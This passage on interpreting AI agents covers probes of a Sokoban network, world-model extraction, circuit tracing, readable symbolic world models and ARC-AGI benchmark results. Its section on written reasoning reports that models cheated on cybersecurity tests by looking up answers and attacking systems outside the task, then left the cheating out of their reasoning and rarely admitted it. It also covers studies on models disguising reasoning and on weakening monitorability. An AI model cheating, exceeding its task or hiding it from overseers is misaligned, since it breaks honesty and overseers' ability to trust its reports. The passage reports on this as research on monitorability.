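Taufeeque and colleagues went further with a network of the same design, inspecting all 96 channels in its three main layers. They found that many were readable without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. They counted 59 channels that hold parts of the plan and 37 that do not, 21 of which they could not interpret.

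To check this division, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute what it could from the current image. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The plan group is larger, so they also erased a random 37 of its channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

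Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to change the network's next move, both by editing their channels directly and by editing through probes. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing through a probe. For the channels that hold the player's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without reliably identifying what causes it.

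Knowing what the channels meant allowed them to read some of the weights between channels and reconstruct how the network makes a plan:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player by starting short pieces of path beside them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square in its channel's direction. This requires information about where a move leads, so these weights contain part of a world model.
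3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers used the explanation to find a repair. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans faded over longer distances. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

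Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan channels do not take route length into account. The network tends to choose short routes because paths grow a few squares at a time, and a short path usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Because the game's reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, someone inspecting the activations could easily assume that they are scores and that longer routes get lower ones. That person would misunderstand why the network normally takes the shorter route.

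The account still leaves the 21 unlabelled channels unexplained. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, although the main findings held in four others. The network's design also made it easier to inspect than most, because each channel is laid out like the board, which showed where to look.

### Extracting a world model from behaviour

An inspector without access to a network's activations can still learn something by giving it goals and watching what it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its design. The proof assumes that:

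- the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change
- the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random
- the agent accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n sub-goals and choices between such sequences
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The extraction method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose an end-to-end policy controlled the corridor robot, and an inspector wanted to recover the chance of slipping on a wet floor. The inspector gives the robot a goal with two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then cross a wet floor 20 times with at most k slips, or turn right first and then cross 20 times with more than k slips. The robot cannot control whether it slips, so it does best by choosing the likelier outcome. If the true chance of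 a slip is 0.2, the odds are:

| k | At most k slips | More than k slips | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 59% | Right |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | Left |

A robot with a δ of 0.1 has to choose correctly both times, because the wrong turn would lower its chance of success too much. Its choice switches at 4 slips in 20, which gives an estimate of 0.2. More generally, if P is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the estimate is at most:

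√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.2, δ is 0.1 and goals have up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.06. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet all the assumptions and still have a very inaccurate model of rare accidents, which may be what an inspector most wants to know about. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the next state need not contain a world model.

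They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the full state, as long as δ is below one half. The extended proof covers an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent only has to get its first choice, the bet, right. After that, it can succeed as often as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less.

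A model extracted in this way may not be one the agent uses. Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows the information exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. The method would also extract a model from a huge table listing the right action for every goal. It recovers the environment's true probabilities only because it assumes that the agent is competent, so it is least reliable where an inspector suspects a mistake. If the inspector instead assumes that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model, the method recovers that model, including its errors, but this assumes that the agent has such a model.

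In practice, the inspector also needs a list of the environment's states and an agent that accepts arbitrary goals, but the maze and Sokoban networks each learned a single task and cannot accept other goals.

### A cognitive model that explains a neural agent

Another approach is to build a surrogate, a readable system that imitates the network. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues built one that works much like a hybrid agent's associative memory.

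A neural agent played a small mission in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which it had to reach either a green beacon for a small reward or an orange one for a larger reward. Whenever there was an orange beacon, the agent clicked on it and moved towards it in a straight line. If the green beacon was in the way, the agent ran into it and received the smaller reward, whereas a competent human player would have gone around it.

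The surrogate uses ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. Each stored instance contains a description of the scene, the action an expert would take and 256 activations from one layer of the network. The surrogate retrieves the instance with the most similar activations and predicts that the agent will take the action stored with it.

It predicted 70.09% of the agent's actions overall and almost all of them when there was only a green beacon. Its accuracy was 36.04% when the green beacon blocked the way to the orange one, and 49.04% when both were present but neither was in the way. In both of these kinds of scene, it retrieved a mixture of "go around" and "click orange" instances. Somers and colleagues concluded that the network did not distinguish between the two kinds of scene, and so had no concept of blocking. A separate analysis supported this conclusion, since the network's activations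 for the two kinds of scene overlapped completely.

The surrogate does not faithfully explain why the agent clicked where it did. The agent never uses the recalled instances, so deleting one could change the explanation but not the action. A single rule, "click orange if it is there, otherwise green", would have predicted the agent's behaviour better than the surrogate did.

The conclusion about the missing concept has more support, but the researchers recorded a layer that helps choose the type of action, such as a click, while a separate branch of the network chooses where to click. Information about whether one beacon blocks another might exist only in that branch, so probing it would have been a more direct test.

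### Circuit tracing in language models

Language models are much larger than these game-playing networks, and their activations are not laid out like a board. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps that led to one particular output. It produces a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through intermediate features, to the output:

1. Researchers train a replacement for some of the model's layers. It reproduces their output using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret.
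2. For a given prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original.
3. They calculate the strength of each link by multiplying a feature's activation by its influence on the next feature or the output, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out.

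The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the corrections make up for whatever the features miss. The survey also describes circuits that stopped working properly when researchers removed the corrections, so the readable part depended on something nobody had interpreted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that when the replacement runs entirely on its own features, its top prediction agrees with the original model's on only about 50% of prompts.

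The graphs also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they can show what the model did with the earlier information that attention retrieved, but not why the model retrieved it. Each graph applies to only one prompt, whereas the weights that Taufeeque and colleagues read in the Sokoban network are the same for every puzzle.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is the easiest record to read, and the experiment with locked files showed that it can influence what an agent does. An inspector still needs to know how much it leaves out.

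Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggest that a model's written reasoning can leave out a great deal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated on some of them, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems outside the task. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and some wrote almost nothing at the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

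An omission does not prove that a model is hiding something, and AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. Earlier models also had little ability to disguise their reasoning on request. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI study in which researchers told 13 models, none newer than GPT-5.2, to change how they reasoned, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

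That reassurance may not last. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Five questions for both kinds of agent

Inspectors usually ask the same few questions about a decision, whatever kind of agent made it. The table compares the answers available for a hybrid agent with those for an end-to-end neural policy.

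| Question | Hybrid agent | End-to-end neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| What did it remember? | A log can list the recalled items and their weights, but not why the encoder rated them as similar. | There is no list of items. A probe can look for a fact that the inspector already has in mind. |
| What did it predict? | An inspector can read the prediction and run the world model on other cases. | Researchers can read planned moves in the Sokoban network, but only part of how it predicts their effects. |
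| Why this action? | The comparison of options gives the reason, provided that nothing bypasses it. | Researchers have partly explained how the Sokoban network chooses a route. |
| What would change it? | The inspector deletes a memory or edits a rule, then reruns the decision. | The inspector changes the input or patches activations, then reruns the decision. |
| How sure is the answer? | The trace does not show this. It depends on tests for bypasses and for symbols with the wrong meaning. | Experiments give success rates, but part of the network remains unexplained. |

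The hybrid agent's advantage on the first three questions is largely that its answers take less effort to get. It produces an answer with every decision, while the answers about Sokoban took several research projects on one small type of network. Those projects also studied a game with well-known rules, so the researchers could guess what a plan would look like.

The two are closer on the fourth question, because an inspector can change either one and rerun it. However, the inspector already knows what it means to delete a memory of a wet corridor, but has to discover what it means to set an activation to 5.5. Changing an activation can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Taufeeque and colleagues designed their erasure test to limit this problem by letting each channel recompute its value from the current image.

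The network studies set a useful standard for hybrid agents too. Because the parts of a network have no labels, the researchers had to test every interpretation, and they included comparisons such as untrained probes and mazes with the cheese in the same place.

The same methods apply to the neural parts of a hybrid agent. The corridor robot's trace could not show whether the encoder had matched the water on the floor or the late-afternoon sunlight. An inspector could train a probe to detect that kind of light in the encoder's activations, subtract the probe's weights from the activations and recalculate the similarity to episode 1. If the similarity fell well below 0.9, but subtracting random weights of the same size made little difference, the sunlight would be at least part of the reason for the match.

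## Do the parts stay readable as the agent becomes more capable?

The agents and networks that researchers have read most closely all play small games. An agent that works in a hospital or a bank needs far more knowledge in its memory and rules. Some researchers argue that any part holding that much knowledge will be hard to read, whether it is code or neural weights. Others expect the knowledge to divide into pieces that people can learn one at a time. Developers also need a reason to keep the readable parts, and recent experiments suggest that the strongest models can do nearly as well without some of them.

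### Does opacity come from the subject matter?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay, disputes the idea that neural networks are hard to understand because they consist of huge blocks of numbers. Its main argument is a thought experiment about a completely different kind of model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 does. That model would have to represent nearly everything people write about, including things that never existed, so the essay predicts that it would also be very hard to interpret at first. If that is right, rewriting a network's knowledge as rules would only give an inspector an enormous number of rules. Unlike the argument about labels, this one applies even if every symbol means what its name suggests.

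The essay also argues that a readable alternative may not exist. Animal brains and the most capable AI systems all consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, while decades of work on other designs produced only specialised tools. According to the essay, digital networks are the easiest to study of the designs known to work, because anyone can copy them and read every weight. Doing the same with a brain would be a massive task.

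Nobody has built the alternative model, so the prediction is still a guess, though evidence from small systems is consistent with it. PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge was much more accurate than WorldCoder's, but it needed far more code. One game isn't enough to show how quickly the number of rules grows with the size of the world.

How long a world model takes to inspect depends as much on how its rules interact as on how many there are. Suppose an inspector needs one minute to check a rule. Checking 1,000 separate rules would take about 17 hours. If any two rules might interact, checking all 499,500 pairs at a minute each would take about four years of full-time work. A large world model is therefore practical to inspect only if most rules affect few others.

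According to one reply to the essay, separate parts are preferable even though every part may be opaque. If an agent keeps its world model in one structure and its estimates of how good each outcome is in another, an inspector at least knows where to look for each. The inspector could replace the world model with a tested one, leave the other part alone and see whether a bad decision disappears. A single network that mixes the two doesn't allow this. The swap can narrow down where a fault lies, but someone still has to find the fault inside a part that may contain billions of weights. The result can also be misleading if the two parts adapted to each other in training.

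### Short algorithms that fill up with complex content

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, doubts that writing the learning algorithm clearly would do much to keep an agent readable. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. Wyeth calls the argument intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

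A commenter on Wyeth's essay asks whether an agent's source code would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If so, the code would also need a vast number of similar facts and would be very hard to read. If not, the agent would have to learn the fact and store it outside the code. The code that trains large language models is also fairly simple, but nobody can understand GPT-3 by reading it.

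Wyeth's most rigorous support comes from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg studies programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The result uses two definitions:

- The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.
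- A predictor can learn a sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake.

Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be complex itself. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p.
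2. Write a program that runs p and always outputs the opposite of what p predicts.
3. p gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
4. The program consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
5. If p can learn every sequence up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n, and p can be at most slightly simpler than that.

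For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the previous digit will repeat. If each digit is the opposite of its guess, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This pattern is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

The theorem doesn't rule out capable agents that stay readable, because it covers only predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including sequences constructed to defeat them. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually get every digit right in any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however random the beginning. An agent has to predict only the world it works in, and a much simpler predictor than the theorem requires may be enough.

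Legg's theorem also rules out only short predictors that can learn everything up to a high complexity, so a long one that people can read one part at a time is still possible under it. Complexity doesn't measure how well something is organised, and a long, clear manual can have the same complexity as a block of random digits. Legg also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. This is a bigger obstacle to getting a formal guarantee about an agent than to tracing one of its decisions.

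Wyeth applies the theorem to a trained language model, not to the algorithm that trained it. The algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained model is very complex, and people compare the trained model to a universal predictor because it can learn new patterns from its prompt. Wyeth adds that a fully compressed object looks like noise, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. A short algorithm may not even make the agent's goal clear. Training a transformer optimises a simple measure of how well it predicts text, but the trained network may pursue a different goal.

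### The argument for one readable world model

Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, is more optimistic. Ruthenis expects advanced agents to develop a separate world model in a consistent format, even if nobody designs them that way:

1. Facts from one area often matter in another. If an agent plays chess with someone while arguing with them, a heated argument may distract the person from the game, and losing the game may affect how they argue.
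2. An agent therefore benefits from pooling everything it knows in one world model that its planner can search.
3. The planner and the agent's other parts all need access to the concepts in that world model, so the concepts need a common format that stays stable over time.
4. Once researchers work out the format, they can read the whole world model without having to decode each concept separately.

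The concepts also have to make sense to people. For this, Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. A planner needs a consistent format but not concepts that people share. If the hypothesis is false, researchers could decode the format perfectly and still find only unfamiliar variables. Designers of a hybrid agent can impose the separation and the format, but the agent could still learn unfamiliar concepts.

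Ruthenis acknowledges that evidence from existing networks is mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model's stored facts to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model wrote as if the tower were in Rome when prompted about the tower, but did not mention it when prompted about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. Ruthenis suggests that researchers may have missed the unified world model, or that one forms only in more capable agents. The second explanation is hard to test before such agents exist.

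The Sokoban network is some evidence for a common format, since each plan channel means the same thing at every square. But that format came partly from the network's designers and partly from training.

Even if Ruthenis is right, an inspector could read only part of the agent. Ruthenis expects an agent's learned habits and goals to lack a common format, so inspectors would have to interpret them one by one. An inspector could therefore read what the agent believed about a corridor without knowing why it preferred one route.

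### Compressing the world into a language people can learn

In 2025, Ruthenis proposed building a readable world model deliberately, without an agent attached. *Research Agenda* outlines a process that would take in a large, varied dataset and produce a world model in symbols. The argument has four steps:

1. People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts, such as a body into organs and cells. Each step is simple enough to hold in mind once the earlier steps are familiar. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this structure.
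2. The shortest complete description of such a world would use the same divisions, because it would state each shared fact only once.
3. A sufficiently powerful compression program would therefore find those divisions.
4. If the program measures length in a language people can already read, such as Python, people should be able to learn to read its output.

Compression might make an agent's rules easier to inspect. Suppose a delivery robot has a separate 40-character slip rule for each of 50 corridors, for a total of 2,000 characters. One general rule of 60 characters and a list of 50 four-character corridor names would take only 260. The inspector would then have one rule to check instead of 50, and could also see that all the corridors work the same way.

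Compression can also make code harder to read. Replacing the name `wet_floor` with `w` saves eight characters each time but removes a clue to what the name means. This is a small case of Wyeth's point about noise. Ruthenis expects some of this and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. One option would be to count every name as the same length.

A more serious objection is that the best vocabulary for describing the world may be alien to people. The compression program could use a little space to define a new language and then write everything else in it. Ruthenis replies that the program would also have to define that language as briefly as possible, starting from Python. In the robot's case, it might define a quantity for "grip" that combines wetness, slope and floor polish. A reader could look up that definition, then any unfamiliar terms in it, until everything was in ordinary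 Python. Defining the quantity with a neural network would take far more space, because the program would have to include every weight.

The reply works only if important concepts have short definitions. Grip may have one, but the difference between a dog and a cat in a photograph may not. If no short definition exists, a network with many weights could be the shortest description. Ruthenis argues that this would not happen in a world structured as the first step describes, so the reply depends on the same assumption as the rest of the proposal.

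A commenter raised Legg's theorem as a reason to doubt that a powerful world model could be interpretable. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they can find the article they need. This is a good answer for an inspector who wants to explain one decision, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to be sure that the model contains no dangerous error, because that requires checking the whole model.

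Ruthenis expects the result to be about as hard to read as a vast codebase and a new physics textbook combined. No working system exists yet. Ruthenis considers the theory for learning abstractions well developed, but has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into suitable datasets. Another commenter thinks the plan would require a major breakthrough in getting computers to write programs from data.

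Some critics also doubt that a readable world model could compete. One guessed, with great uncertainty, that a model of "GPT-10" quality would be about as useful as GPT-6 if people understood it only as well as they understand their own knowledge. Developers can make neural networks easier to read by limiting their connections, but one estimate is that useful limits make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. A researcher who had worked on such networks called this estimate pessimistic because the team had not tried hard to make training efficient.

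### AlexNot, a purely symbolic solver

AlexNot, a small system with no neural network, already uses compression to find readable programs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid.

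AlexNot searches for programs that compress the examples well, meaning short programs that make few errors. It starts with pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting, then runs an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying programs and keeping the better ones. It returns a range of possible programs. Case and Danger describe its reasoning as completely readable.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the top three entries in the 2025 competition scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% on private puzzles at $0.20 each. AlexNot's score was close to the third-placed entry's, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost per puzzle.

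Scores have since risen sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and the winner scored 91.25%. Large language models had reached similar scores by July. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at what Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls a negligible cost per task. Some much smaller networks also beat AlexNot. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million parameters that scored about 17%.

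| System | Type | ARC-AGI-2 score | Reported cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| Cognizant's small model | Neural | About 17% | Not given |
| NVARC, winner in 2025 | Neural | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Neural | 90.4% | Not given |

The systems did not all solve the same set of puzzles, but that doesn't explain such a large gap at the top. AlexNot shows that readable reasoning can take very few resources, but it doesn't show that such reasoning can match the best neural systems. Combining it with NVARC raised the score, but NVARC's answers come without a program to read. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can contribute to hybrid systems, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

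### Four ways to model an unfamiliar game

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested more directly whether capable agents benefit from a readable world model. The study used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that OPINE-World also plays. All the agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could write and run Python. There were four variants, and each one after the first added something to the one before:

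- The text variant kept a written description of the game's rules in a file.
- The executable variant also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, along with a planner.
- The simplification variant also received regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with shared rules.
- The verification variant also received templates for the program and tools to test it. The main tool was a replay test like OPINE-World's.

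Rodionov ran every variant with two language models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, and two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "xhigh". Each combination played each game once. The score, out of 100, depends on how many levels the agent completed and how many actions it used compared with first-time human players. The last column of the table shows how many times as much computation the verification variant used as the text variant, measured in weighted tokens.

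| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Verification cost ÷ text cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program did not reliably help. With gpt-5.5, the text variant beat the executable variant at both effort levels. Rodionov suggests that building the simulator took effort away from solving the game. The text variant could still write short scripts, so the result does not show that code itself is unhelpful.

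Simplification raised the executable variant's score in three of the four settings, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This is encouraging because replacing special cases with general rules should also make a program easier to read. Simplification lowered the score in the weakest setting, perhaps because repeated rewriting damaged models that were only partly right. Rodionov did not test whether people could understand any of the programs.

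The verification variant came first in every setting. It combined the replay test with templates and extra tools, so the study can't show which of them helped. It also used the most computation, and Rodionov did not give the text variant an equal amount.

Even in this variant, the program did not necessarily determine the agent's actions, because the language model could ignore the prompts' instructions to use the planner and run the tests.

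### Results with a stronger model

Rodionov then compared the text and verification variants using a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, and slightly updated software. The games have 183 levels, and the human baseline for completing them all is 17,135 actions.

| Effort | Variant | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Cost (millions of weighted tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | Text | 92.34 | 5 | Not reported | 32.3 |
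| xhigh | Verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| max | Text | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| max | Verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At maximum effort, the text variant completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It did not need to maintain a program, simplify it or test it against the record.

These scores may not carry over to new games. ARC-AGI-3's designers meant the public games to be an easier demonstration set. Both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol also came out after those games became public. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still have recognised a game from its screen. In ARC Prize's official test, gpt-5.6-sol scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the much lower score does not by itself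 show that the model had seen the public games before.

The study ran each game only once, so it also can't show how much scores vary by chance. In the gpt-5.5 xhigh setting, the verification variant scored 4.76 on a game where the text variant scored 90.56. The verification variant did much better on that game in the other settings, including a perfect 100 with gpt-5.4. A difference of that size on one game changes the average over 25 games by 3.4 points. With gpt-5.5 xhigh, the verification variant led the text variant by 2.3 points, and the text variant led the executable variant by 2.8, so one unlucky run could explain either gap.

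The consistent ranking is better evidence. If all four variants were equally good, the same one would come first in all four main settings by chance in about one in 64 studies. The verification variant probably has an advantage on these games, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### The incentive to keep a readable model

With gpt-5.6-sol at maximum effort, choosing the verification variant over the text variant would take 3.4 times as much computation, raise the score by 2.8 points and reduce the number of actions by 23%. The extra computation could be worthwhile for a robot, whose mistakes can cause damage, but not for software that can easily try again. In the main study, a better model helped more than added structure. Averaged over the four variants, switching from gpt-5.4 to gpt-5.5 raised the score by about 24 points at both effort levels, while the best and worst variants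 within a setting differed by 5 to 14 points.

If developers dropped the program and kept the text, inspectors could still read the text, and many people would find it easier than code. But inspectors could no longer run the model on a new situation or replay the record to find the model's mistakes. The agent's short scripts might also contain reasoning that never reached the notes. Developers who care mainly about scores would have little reason to maintain these checks, so customers or regulators who want them may have to ask for them.

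Other results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that an inspector who sees only an agent's notes can miss much of the information it uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% this way. With software that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Faisal reports a similar gap for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved. These gaps give developers a strong incentive to preserve the reasoning.

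The notes can also become harder to read. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's description of the model building a "dense compact symbolic world model" of each game. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". ARC Prize explains that it records the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. The note is symbolic and evidently useful to the model, but few people could follow it without that explanation. The benchmark rewards completing levels in few actions, so making the notes understandable to people doesn't improve a model's score.

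Making an agent more capable can also involve keeping complete records. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for the best paper in the 2026 ARC Prize with a method that lets a model use code to search its full history of observations and actions. An inspector could search the same history and log the model's searches to see which past events it had looked up before each move.
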